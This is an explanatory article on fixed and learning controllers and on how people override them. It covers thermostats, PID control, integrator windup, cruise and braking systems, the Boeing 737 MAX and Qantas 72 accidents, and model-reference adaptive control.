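# Fixed automatic control, learning control and human override

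## Feedback controllers, learning controllers and human override

Automatic control uses a device, in place of a person's constant attention, to keep a machine or process doing what someone wants. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C, cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver chose, and an autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading. The part that turns sensor readings into commands is called the controller, and the room, car or aircraft is called the plant. Most controllers apply one rule to their readings for as long as they run. Others keep changing their rule as they run, based on what they have measured. A person can usually override either kind by replacing, limiting or stopping its command. The two kinds can behave quite differently during the override and the next day.

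### The feedback loop

An on-off thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the target, or setpoint. If the room is too cold, the controller signals the furnace's gas valve to open. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts physically on the plant. As the house warms, the reading rises, and the controller shuts the valve again. This is called feedback because each command changes the room temperature, which then affects the next command. Most thermostats turn the furnace on a little below the setpoint and off a little above it, so that it doesn't constantly switch on and off.

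The on-off rule leaves the temperature swinging. A smoother rule computes how much heat to apply, and the usual one is the PID formula (proportional, integral, derivative):

u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the command, say the furnace's power, and e is the error, the setpoint minus the reading. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set how strongly each term counts. Åström and Hägglund (2019) explain that the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term accounts for past errors, and the derivative term anticipates future errors by extending the current trend in a straight line. Engine, cruise and traction control all use the formula, and Åström and Hägglund make an educated guess that industry installs billions of PID loops every year.

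The proportional term alone cannot keep the room at its set temperature on a cold day. If Kp is 20% of full power per degree and the house needs 40% power to hold steady, the proportional term supplies that 40% only when the error is two degrees, so the room settles at 18°C. Operators once corrected this by hand, adding a constant called "reset" to the command. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows how integral action replaced this manual correction. The integral term adds up the error over time and raises the power until the error reaches zero, at which point it supplies the whole 40%. The derivative term reduces power when the room is warming fast, which limits the overshoot, but it also magnifies sensor noise. This can make heater power fluctuate wildly, and physicists at the University of Exeter often prefer to leave the derivative term out when the sensor is noisy.

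Even a furnace that can only be fully on or off can follow such a rule. *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* (Haidekker, 2014) describes running the furnace for part of a fixed cycle. Eight minutes in every 30, for example, averages about 27% of full power.

The controller's output, u, changes constantly, but the three gains keep the values the installer set. A controller is fixed if the rule it uses to compute its output does not change.

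### Why "adaptive" was hard to define

Even a thermostat with a fixed control rule responds to the weather. The trade magazine Machine Design calls ordinary feedback adaptive "in a limited sense", because it compensates for modest changes. What more must a controller do to be called adaptive without that qualification?

Aircraft of the 1950s flew from near stalling speed to well above the speed of sound, and from ground level to almost no air, and no single set of gains suited the whole range. This gave their designers a practical reason to define adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the first engineering definition to Drenick and Shahbender in 1957. They took the idea from biology and defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Within two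 or three years there were many rival definitions, as engineers disagreed about what had to change, in response to what, how fast, and from whose viewpoint. In 1959, Bellman and Kalaba based their definition on the designer's knowledge rather than the mechanism, calling a control process adaptive when the designer knew very little about the system's dynamics, or even about the statistics of its random inputs.

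Cooper, Gibson and colleagues (1960), in *A Survey of the Philosophy and State of the Art*, a Purdue University report for the US Air Force, admitted that no definition of an adaptive system was generally accepted and added a fairly precise one of their own. Their adaptive system continuously measures its performance against some index and modifies its own parameters, in a closed loop, to approach the optimum. To do so, it must identify the process, decide on a change and make it. But they also cited with approval the engineer Truxal's definition, which counts a system as adaptive if someone designed it "with an adaptive viewpoint", something nobody can check by examining a device.

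Definitions by structure had a subtler problem, which *Adaptive Control Theory*, a late-1960s article in the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, explains well. It describes an adaptive controller as having two levels. The lower level applies a control policy, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the upper level selects the policy. However, the boundary between a single policy and a choice between policies depends on who draws the diagram. An on-off relay, the mechanism in a household thermostat, gives full output whether the error is large or small, so the ratio of output to error rises as the error shrinks. In 1958 Aseltine and colleagues had classed the relay as "passively adaptive" for this reason. If the relay itself counts as one of the allowed policies, it is no longer adaptive. A simple servo, a motor that drives itself to a commanded position, becomes adaptive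 if each policy is "hold this one voltage". The article concludes that every controller is adaptive in some sense, and that "adaptive" describes a relation between a controller, a plant and a purpose.

Defining "adaptive" by results worked no better. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), in the Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology, found that existing definitions overlapped and sometimes contradicted each other, and used a set by Glorioso as an example. Glorioso calls a system adaptive if it responds acceptably, by some performance criterion, when its environment or its own structure changes. This definition includes a good fixed thermostat, which keeps a room warm when the weather turns cold, and excludes a self-adjusting controller that adjusts itself badly.

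George Zames offered a much later definition in 1996, which Dumont and Huzmezan repeat in *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*. Under this definition, a non-adaptive controller relies only on prior information, while an adaptive one also uses information that arrives afterwards. This is close to what most engineers mean, but taken literally it makes a thermostat adaptive, because the room temperature is information that arrives afterwards. Dumont and Huzmezan use a narrower definition, in which an adaptive controller has a fixed structure and a mechanism that automatically adjusts its parameters from later information.

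By 1970 the control theorist K. S. Fu was deliberately avoiding the word "adaptive" and complaining of a "terminology war". A year later Yakov Tsypkin called adaptation and learning about as fashionable and as vague as any terms in the field. *Intelligent Learning Control* (Antsaklis, 1995) quotes both and proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a learning controller needs a memory to keep past knowledge for use in similar situations. By this rule, a controller that recalculates the same gains every winter adapts but does not learn. Antsaklis had also complained in a 1988 panel discussion, *Machine Learning in a Dynamic World*, edited by Kokar, that authors were using "learning" for what engineers had previously called a converging or an adaptive algorithm.

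Each of these definitions is reasonable for the devices it was written to describe, but the ones broad enough to suit everybody also include thermostats.

### A test for the line

Someone who may have to override a controller needs to know whether it still behaves as it did when they tried it out last month, more than they need a settled definition of "learning". To check, a tester records a set of readings, the controller's starting state and the commands that follow. After the controller has run for a month, the tester restores the starting state, presents the same readings and compares the commands. If operating experience has changed the response, it is a learning controller. This test is based on the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, which identifies an adaptive system by its changing response to the same situation and tests for this by repeating one task and watching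 for a change in performance. Regulators have since drawn their own distinctions for other purposes.

In this test, "starting state" covers quantities that change within hours, such as the last reading and the accumulated error. After a bitter night, a PID controller has a large accumulated error and will put out more heat at 19°C than the same controller when new. Its rule has not changed, so the tester resets the accumulated error. The tester leaves gains, network weights and stored records as they were at the end of the month. This distinction is a convention about time-scale, and some border cases depend on it. If the thermostat has a clock, the time of day counts as a reading. The comparison should be made on a workbench with recorded readings, because a sticking valve or a draughty window changes the plant without changing the controller. A technician who alters a gain changes the rule,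 but that change does not come from experience. If a controller makes some of its choices at random, the tester needs many repetitions to compare the pattern of its commands.

A positive result is also more informative than a negative one. A learning controller that encountered nothing new in a mild month may respond exactly as before and then change in the first hard frost, so someone still has to look at the design after a negative result.

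In this example, a house has a setpoint of 20°C, a room temperature of 18°C, an outside temperature of 0°C and an error sum of zero. Halfway through the month, the owner insulates the attic. The figures that follow are invented, but the pattern is general.

A fixed PID controller with the gain used earlier keeps the same rule, so it commands 40% power on the first day and 40% a month later. By then, that is more heat than the house needs, and feedback will reduce the excess as the room warms.

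The second controller uses gain scheduling, a table of gains that an engineer prepared in advance for different conditions. At 0°C outside, the table gives 25% per degree, so the command is 50%; at 10°C outside, it gives 15% per degree, so the command is 30%. The gains may change several times a day, but the same outdoor temperature always leads to the same row of an unchanging table, so under the test this is a fixed controller. Specialists have classified gain scheduling both as adaptive and as non-adaptive. Åström's *Adaptive Feedback Control* (1987) reviews it among the general methods of adaptive control, whereas Cooper and colleagues had earlier set preprogrammed adjustment apart because it cannot deal with conditions that nobody foresaw. Dumont and Huzmezan write that the parameters merely vary "in a predetermined fashion", and add that gain scheduling eventually solved the flight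 control problem with which adaptive control had begun.

The third is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights. An algorithm set the weights from the heating records of other houses before the product went on sale, and nothing alters them afterwards. If the network commands 46% on the first day, it commands 46% a month later. *Information Theory, Learning Systems, and Self-Organizing Control Systems* (1967), a report by Scope Incorporated for the US Office of Naval Research, calls this a "trained system", one whose internal state is frozen when training ends. Its example is a device with fixed resistors whose values were chosen by a training procedure. The report still counts such devices as learning systems because they learned once. For a person using the override, however, the learning is over, and the network is as constant as the PID formula, though much harder to predict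 by reading its rule.

The answer is different for a self-tuning controller. An inner loop controls the furnace as usual, while an outer loop uses recent commands and temperatures to estimate how the house responds, then recalculates the inner loop's gains. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) distinguishes adaptation, which continuously adjusts the parameters using the loop's regular signals, from gain scheduling, which uses a direct measurement of the surroundings. No one enters the attic change into the controller, but its estimate of the heat loss falls over the following days, and the readings that led to 40% power on the first day now lead to 28%.

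The last controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Here the reward might be comfort minus the cost of fuel. The field is closely related to that of the self-tuner, and Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues titled "Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control." After a month, the controller's response may differ in shape as well as size, with no heat at five in the morning and strong heating at half past six, because that pattern earned more reward. Some of its commands are also partly experiments. The control theorist Feldbaum argued in 1960 that the controller of an uncertain system has to probe the system as well as steer it, and that too much of either interferes with the other.

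### Border cases

Adaptive cruise control is normally a fixed controller, despite the name. A radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the controller slows the car to keep a chosen gap, then returns to the set speed when the road clears. "Adaptive" refers to the car's changing speed. The same gap, closing speed and settings produce the same braking a month later. A version that learned each driver's preferred gap would be a learning controller.

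Engine fuel trim, by contrast, learns, although it is not generally thought of as intelligent. The engine computer calculates how much fuel to inject for the incoming air, and an oxygen sensor in the exhaust detects whether the mixture was too rich or too lean. A short-term correction responds immediately and changes from second to second. If it stays in one direction, because an injector is clogging or air is leaking in, the computer gradually adjusts a long-term correction and keeps that value after the driver switches off the engine. The same readings then lead to, say, 8% more fuel than when the car was new. The long-term correction is mathematically similar to the integral term in a PID controller, but its stored value lasts longer, so it counts as learning under the time-scale convention. The computer can adjust the fuel only within set limits, and it turns on a warning lamp when it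 reaches them.

Some controllers tune themselves once and then stop. Dumont and Huzmezan distinguish self-tuning, which updates the parameters continuously, from auto-tuning, which ends when the parameters have nearly settled and suits processes that change slowly or not at all. An auto-tuned furnace controller learns for an afternoon and then stays fixed for years, until someone restarts the tuning. If a person adjusts the valve by hand during tuning, the controller can be left with poor gains for that whole period. Dumont and Huzmezan also describe iterative control, in which engineers run a fixed controller, study the data, install a redesigned one and repeat. A company does much the same when it retrains a frozen network on its customers' records and releases a new version each quarter, so the product changes even though each version is fixed.

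The newest case is the software agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other programs, including the heating. Its weights are frozen, but it writes notes after each task and reads them before the next. One note may record that the owner turned the heat down at ten o'clock three nights running. With that note, the same readings lead to a different command a month later. This counts as learning under the 1978 definition in the Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology, even though no parameter has changed. The Encyclopedia treated anything that uses information from one interaction to do better in later ones as a learning system, and it placed systems that alter stored statements on the same spectrum as those that alter parameters. The agent also passes the test for learning, provided the tester leaves the notes in place. By Antsaklis's rule about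 memory, it is an even better example of a learner than the self-tuning furnace. A practical advantage is that the owner can read a note and delete it, which nobody can do with a single lesson spread over millions of weights.

### Kinds of override

A person can override any of these controllers by changing the target, taking over the actuator or stopping the system. Turning the thermostat from 20°C to 16°C changes the target, but the controller keeps following the same rule. Working the gas valve by hand or pressing a car's brake pedal takes over the actuator, and the person then has to do the controlling. Switching the furnace off stops the system and leaves the temperature uncontrolled, which is harmless in a house in mild weather, but an aircraft in flight still needs to be controlled.

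An override can act on the plant directly or through the software, and this difference matters as much as the kind of override. A breaker in the supply line or a hand crank on a valve works whatever the software is computing. An "off" button on a touch screen sends a message, and the furnace stops only if the software reads the message, gives it priority over everything else and carries it out. On many computers the power button works both ways. A short press sends the operating system a request to shut down, and holding the button for several seconds cuts the power through the hardware. A change of target is nearly always sent as a message. A takeover or a stop can work either way, and users often cannot tell from the outside which they have.

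A fixed controller treats the message according to a fixed rule, so, barring faults, a successful trial is good evidence that the message will work next year. A learning controller may change how it treats the message. Scope Incorporated described a version of this problem in 1967. In its simplest adaptive system, an outside trainer can adjust the internal state directly. Its "self-organizing" system adds built-in goals and an evaluator that directs the adaptation, and the trainer can only influence the evaluator's decision, much as a teacher influences a pupil. The engineers were considering training, not emergencies, but a person who can act only through the evaluator is in a weak position to stop anything, because the system weighs the instruction as one more piece of evidence.

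### Four conditions for an override to work

For an override to work, the person has to notice that it is needed, act in time, and have enough authority, meaning control over enough of the actuator's range. Afterwards, nothing must undo the override's effect, and a learning controller must not adapt wrongly in response to it.

Suppose the temperature sensor has slipped behind a cold pipe and reads 12°C while the room is at 27°C. A family at home will feel the heat, but a family checking the display from a hotel will see only 12°C. A house takes an hour or so to become unpleasant, so there is time to step in; in a car there may be only a second or two. People can react very quickly when they are already engaged. The Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control cites work by Young and colleagues from 1964 on people tracking a moving signal. When the sign of the input was reversed,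 they corrected their response in under half a second, whereas a simple servo goes into oscillation. Those operators were already busy with the task, unlike someone who has left it to a controller for the past hour.

A person who reacts quickly may still lack authority over the outcome. A dial that shifts the setpoint by at most two degrees cannot correct for a sensor that is wrong by fifteen, and opening a window may not offset a furnace at full power. Closing the valve or switching off the breaker shuts the furnace down.

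What a controller does after an override is easier to overlook. A programmable thermostat, which does no learning, returns to its schedule at six in the morning and cancels the change the owner made at midnight. A self-tuning controller can cause a worse problem. If the owner opens the breaker while the controller keeps commanding 60% power, the controller records a strong command and a cooling room. It lowers its estimate of what the furnace can do and raises its gains to compensate, so the house overheats when the power comes back. IEEE's *Adaptive Control* recommends adaptive methods for damaged equipment because of this same ability to re-identify a degraded plant and compensate for it without a library of known faults. A person holding a valve half shut produces almost the same measurements as a jammed valve, so the controller will compensate for the person too unless a designer has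 given it a separate signal that someone is holding the valve.

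## Overriding a controller with fixed rules

An override does not change the rules of a fixed controller, so the designer can work out in advance what each override will do. Industrial controllers usually have a selector with two positions, automatic and manual. In automatic, the controller's command goes to the valve or heater. In manual, the operator sets the command, and the controller's calculation has no effect on the actuator. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) treats the "accel" and "decel" buttons of a cruise control as this kind of manual control. While the driver holds a button down, the throttle signal rises or falls at a constant rate.

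### Ways to build in an override

A selector can be a physical switch or a setting in a program. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, part of the manual for an industrial controller, describes a "software manual" mode in which the operator enters a percentage and the program uses it as the output. This bypasses the PID formula, but the number still passes through the program, so the mode does not help if the program has failed.

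A driver has no time to look for a mode selector, so cars give certain controls priority. Pressing the brake pedal, for example, cancels cruise control. The driver would brake anyway, so they don't have to think about switching modes.

Another method is a force threshold. A lane-keeping system steers with a motor designed to be weak enough for the driver to overpower, and it gives way when a sensor in the steering column measures enough opposing force. Aircraft autopilots use similar thresholds. On the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the Ethiopian accident investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), the autopilot will engage only if the pilot is putting less than 5 pounds of force on the control column and less than 3 pounds on the wheel. A car's threshold has to be high enough that a knee against the steering wheel doesn't switch the system off,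 but low enough that a tired or weak driver still can.

A designer can also limit the controller's authority. If a motor can move a control surface by two degrees and the pilot's controls can offset four, the pilot can always cancel what the motor does. The limit has to apply to the total movement, not just to each command. If each command can add two degrees and nothing limits the number of commands, two commands will use up all four degrees that the pilot can offset.

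Finally, a separate cut-out switch removes power from the actuator. This is the most reliable way to stop an unwanted command, but it also disables everything else that uses the actuator, sometimes including the person's own controls.

### Cars and thermostats

Cruise control is among the easiest controllers to override. Pressing the brake cancels it, and it stays off until the driver presses "set" or "resume". Pressing the accelerator only suspends it, and the car returns to the set speed when the driver lets go. The driver can't slow down by lifting a foot as usual, because it is already off the accelerator. Of the four conditions for an effective override (noticing, acting in time, having enough authority, and nothing undoing the effect), cruise control easily meets the last two, because the brakes of a car in good condition are stronger than its engine and the controller doesn't resume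 by itself. The driver still has to notice the problem and move a foot to the brake in time.

Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver much less time to intervene. UN Regulation 152 covers it for cars and light vans. The system detects a likely collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The driver can override it at any time by a conscious action, such as steering or pushing the accelerator to the floor. Pressing the brake gently doesn't reduce the system's braking, because the driver is also trying to slow the vehicle, only with less force.

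If the system brakes for a shadow or a metal sign, the driver is allowed to override it but may not have time, because the car may lose much of its speed before the surprised driver understands what is happening. If the override were easier, a driver who panicked and pressed the wrong pedal could cancel braking that was needed. Regulators are still working on how to balance these risks. *UN Regulation No. 152*, GlobalAutoRegs' list of documents on the rule, includes a French proposal from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

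A driver cannot override stability control with the pedals. The system compares how fast the car is turning with how fast it should be turning at that steering angle, then brakes individual wheels to reduce the difference. The driver sets the controller's target by steering, but has no pedal for braking a single wheel. Many cars have a button that weakens the system or switches it off, which helps when the wheels need to spin to get out of deep snow. The system normally comes back on the next time the car starts. Drivers have no time to reach for the button in a skid, so they have to decide beforehand whether to override the system.

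These car systems may contain neural networks, but they don't learn on the road. GlobalAutoRegs explains that retraining a regulated automotive safety system produces a new version, which must be validated again before release. Between updates, a driver can expect an override to work the same way each time.

If an owner changes a thermostat's temperature at midnight, the schedule may cancel the change at six in the morning. The "hold" button can prevent this. A permanent hold keeps the chosen temperature until the owner releases it, while a temporary hold lasts only until the next scheduled change. Both change only the target temperature. A hold can't make a furnace run after its internal safety switch has detected overheating, or make a heat pump skip the few minutes of rest its compressor needs between starts. The owner has plenty of time to act, and the most likely failure is that nothing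 ends the override, as when an owner forgets a hold and heats an empty house for a fortnight.

### What the controller carries through an override

A fixed controller's rule doesn't change during an override, but its state can, and that alone can cause trouble afterwards. Suppose a heater runs under PI control, which is the PID formula without the derivative term. The controller's proportional gain is 10% of full power per °C, and its integral gain is 1% per °C per minute. The room is at its target temperature, and the integral term supplies the 40% of full power needed to keep it there.

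The user then forces the heater off at a wall switch for an hour, during which the room stays 3 °C below target. The controller receives no signal from the switch. It registers only a cold room, so it adds 3% to the integral term every minute. After 60 minutes the term has grown by 180 percentage points, from 40% to 220%. When the user turns the switch back on, the command is:

u = 10 × 3 + 220 = 250%

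The heater can deliver only 100%, so it runs at full power. That is reasonable while the room is cold, but when the room reaches its target, the integral term alone is still more than twice full power. At 2 °C above target, the proportional term subtracts 20%, leaving a command of 200%. The integral term is now falling by 2% a minute, and it must fall from 220% to 120% before the heater begins to throttle back. If the room stays 2 °C too warm, this takes 50 minutes, and the command takes another 30 to return to 40%. The real figures would differ somewhat, because the integral term grows a little more while the room warms up and would fall faster if the room were hotter than this.

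Engineers call this integrator windup, and it can happen without any human involvement. Åström and Murray simulate a car with cruise control set to 20 metres per second when it meets a 6° hill. Even with the throttle fully open, the engine produces only slightly more torque than the car needs to counteract gravity, so the car recovers speed slowly and the integral term keeps growing. The car regains its set speed about 20 seconds after the hill begins, but the throttle stays fully open, so the speed overshoots and takes about another 15 seconds to settle. A driver who overrides cruise control with the accelerator can cause the opposite error. Without windup protection, the integral term falls while the car is above the set speed, so the car slows below that speed after the driver releases the pedal.

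Fixes for windup are called anti-windup. The simplest is to stop adding to the integral term when the command reaches its limit, as Rockwell Automation's controller does. In the heater example, the command would reach 100% after ten minutes, and the integral term would stay at 70% for the rest of the hour. On return, the heater would still start at full power, but it would drop below full power as soon as the room passed its target.

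Åström and Murray describe a more thorough method, which feeds the difference between the actual and the calculated command back into the integral term:

rate of change of integral term = Ki·e + Kaw(u − ua)

Here ua is the command the controller has calculated, u is what the actuator is doing, and Kaw sets how quickly the correction works. In normal running the two commands are equal and the extra term is zero. If the heater is off, u is zero, and the extra term pulls the calculated command down towards zero. With Kaw at 1 per minute, the calculated command in the example settles at 3%, where the correction balances the 3% a minute that the cold room adds. When the user returns to automatic, the heater starts at 3% and builds up gradually. The controller has been following the manual setting, so there is no jump when it takes over, which engineers call bumpless transfer.

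A smooth return isn't always what the user wants. Someone coming home to a cold room would probably prefer full power to 3%. Some processes work better if they resume where they left off. A chapter on controlling acidity, published by Taylor & Francis, recommends putting the controller in manual whenever the feed pump stops, then restarting it at the output it had when last in automatic, which would be 40% in the heater example. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviewed several such ad hoc schemes and offered a general procedure that unified them.

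The method with the feedback term works only if u is the actuator's true state. Åström and Murray calculate u from a model of the actuator, and such a model includes the heater's limits but not a wall switch that is turned off. The switch therefore has to send the controller a signal, or the user has to select manual on the controller. Otherwise the controller's command differs from the heater's true state for the whole hour.

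### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a fixed rule can defeat an override even when the override works as designed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

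MCAS was a rule in the flight control computer that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. Too high an angle makes a wing stall and lose much of its lift. The rule applied when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser sets the aircraft's trim, the attitude it tends to hold when nobody touches the controls. The pilot's column moves the elevators, the smaller hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

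Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with electric trim switches under their thumbs, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral each time. On other 737s, pulling back on the column, the most instinctive response, interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this older override while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling back.

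The day before the crash, the Lion Air aircraft received a replacement sensor that read 21° too high. That evening another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta and met the same repeated nose-down trim. They stopped it with the stabiliser's cut-out switches and landed safely. This override met all four conditions for the length of one flight. But in their report after landing, the crew didn't mention the switches or the continuous stall warning. Mechanics worked on the faults the crew had listed and released the aircraft with the same sensor.

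The captain on the next morning's flight used the thumb switches to counter MCAS more than 20 times in about five minutes. The stabiliser stayed between roughly 4.5 and 6.3 units, where each unit is one degree, 4 is level and 0 is fully nose-down. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs mostly lasted a second or two, while MCAS commands lasted up to eight seconds. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. The first officer was by then pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force, but neither pilot used the cut-out switches.

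The Ethiopian crew did use them. EAIB's record of the flight shows why that wasn't enough:

| Time after first activation | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 s | MCAS trims nose-down; the captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 s | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS activates again, and the captain reverses it with 9 seconds of trim | back to 2.3 |
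| about 38 s | The crew sets the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 43 s | MCAS issues a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| about 1 min 50 s | The first officer tries the manual trim wheel without success | 2.3 |
| about 3 min 10 s | The crew has restored electric trim and makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS activates for the last time | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in nine seconds. Two unopposed activations of that size would have moved it from 4.6 units to the nose-down end of its range. Each activation was limited in size, but the limit didn't protect the pilots because MCAS could start again from wherever the last activation had left the stabiliser.

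The cut-out switches worked, as the third command shows. But they also cut power to the motor that the pilots' thumb switches used, and the crew had set them while the stabiliser was still more than two degrees nose-down of where it started. The crew could then move it only with a hand-turned wheel beside the seats, which took too much force to turn, according to Aviation Safety Network, a database of air accidents. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots, and air loads on the tail grow with speed. For two and a half minutes the crew held the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds on the column. They then turned the electric trim back on, presumably to move the stabiliser, and this turned MCAS back on too. The recording ended 23 seconds after MCAS last activated.

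Judged by the four conditions, the crew acted in time, reaching the switches in under 40 seconds despite a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds. Noticing the cause was harder than it should have been. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but EAIB found that the software showed it only to the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional indicator. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian had bought it. Authority failed on flight 302 because the override stopped the motor but didn't give the crew enough strength to reverse the trim it had already applied. The last condition also failed, because turning the trim motor back on brought back the fault.

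Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the accident. BEA (2023), the French air accident bureau, accepted EAIB's conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's actions, especially before MCAS first activated. The American NTSB objected to EAIB's finding that pilots lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent it to every operator four months earlier. The NTSB also concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The crew's flying did matter, because the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight and the extra speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. Better documentation would probably have helped less, since the crew found the cut-out switches but could not turn the trim wheel.

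Boeing changed all three features of the rule. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and a pilot can overcome its total effect with the column. The last change matters most for an override because it protects even a crew that never works out what is wrong.

### Qantas flight 72

An extra sensor doesn't guarantee an effective override either. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down by more than 8°. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. People without seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian investigators'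 final report, states that at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the sidestick sends signals to computers that move the elevators. The computers received angle-of-attack readings from three independent units and normally averaged the first two. If either of those two readings deviated from the other two units' readings, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds before accepting new readings. If the reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit. The method handled single spikes and steady errors well.

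On this flight, one unit sent false spikes, two of them 1.2 seconds apart. The first made the computers hold the old value. The second was present just as the hold ended, so the computers accepted it. They averaged a false 50.6° with a true 2.3° and got about 26°, which would mean a severe stall. One protective function responded with 4° of nose-down elevator, and another, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. While the false value stayed above the functions' threshold, the captain's sidestick did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

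The captain noticed and acted immediately, but could not control the aircraft for those few seconds. The crew couldn't clear the stream of warnings, identify the cause or be sure that the aircraft wouldn't dive again, so they diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. A selector or cut-out switch would have been little use in the first dive, because no pilot could have found it within two seconds. Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

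### The case for limiting the pilot

The functions that put the Qantas aircraft into a dive are part of its flight-envelope protection, which stops the pilot from leaving the envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which the aircraft can fly safely. In its normal mode, an A330 prevents the pilot from stalling it. This can make a pilot more effective in an emergency. For example, a pilot trying to avoid a mountain can pull the stick fully back and get close to the most lift the wing will give, without having to judge where the stall begins.

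ATSB's investigation offers some evidence that this protection carries little risk. Flight 72 was the only known case in which this design flaw caused a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The designers had also limited what a false reading could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits for two seconds of high readings, but the computers reject a faulty unit after one second, so spikes like these couldn't set it off. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. MCAS had no comparable safeguard, and in both fatal crashes it first activated within a few thousand feet of the surface.

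These figures measure how rarely the protection misfires. They don't include the stalls it has prevented, which are much harder to count because a prevented stall may look like an ordinary flight. But the Qantas dives killed nobody, so preventing even one fatal stall in those 28 million hours would outweigh them.

Airline pilots do stall aircraft when the protection is missing. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, another A330, over the Atlantic. The flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection, one of the pilots held the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the ocean, killing all 228 people aboard. This is only one accident, and the sensor failure that removed the protection also confused the crew. The failure also weakens the case for envelope protection, because it shows that the protection can disappear just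 when pilots most need it.

A compromise is to make the limit soft. On Boeing's 777, the column becomes much heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit. A soft limit would have given the Qantas captain some authority during the first two seconds. It would also let a determined but mistaken pilot stall the aircraft, because a force threshold cannot distinguish a correct pull, like the Qantas captain's, from a disastrous one, like the Air France pilot's.

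## Overriding a controller that retunes itself

An adaptive controller's gains can change during an override, as the self-tuning furnace controller's did when its owner opened the breaker. How far the gains move and how long they take to recover depend on the method of adaptation.

### Model-reference adaptive control

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer writes the desired behaviour as a formula, the reference model. While the plant runs, the controller computes how the model would respond to the same target and takes the difference:

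e = y − ym

Here y is the plant's output and ym is the model's. A parameter θ, usually a gain, scales the command, and the controller keeps moving θ in the direction that makes e smaller.

Whitaker and colleagues at MIT developed an early recipe for this in the late 1950s, for aircraft, and engineers still call it the MIT rule. It pictures ½e² as a hill and moves θ downhill. The slope of the hill is e·∂e/∂θ, which gives:

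dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ

The factor ∂e/∂θ measures how much the error would change if θ changed slightly. The designer chooses γ, which sets the speed of adaptation.

Suppose a motor should turn at the speed set on a dial, r. The motor's speed is k times its voltage, and the controller applies a voltage of θ·r. The error, e, is kθr − r, and its sensitivity to θ is kr. The designer doesn't know k but knows it is positive, and so can absorb it into γ, leaving dθ/dt = −γ·r·e. If k is 2, θ settles at 0.5. If the motor weakens until k is 1, it turns too slowly, e becomes negative, and θ rises to 1, which restores the right speed.

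Suppose the motor is healthy, the dial is at 10, γ is 0.001 per second, and someone stops the shaft with a brake. The error is −10, so the rule raises θ by 0.1 every second, just as it would if the motor were weakening. After ten seconds, θ has gone from 0.5 to 1.5. When the person releases the brake, the motor runs at 30 instead of 10, and the excess takes about 15 seconds to shrink from 20 to 1.

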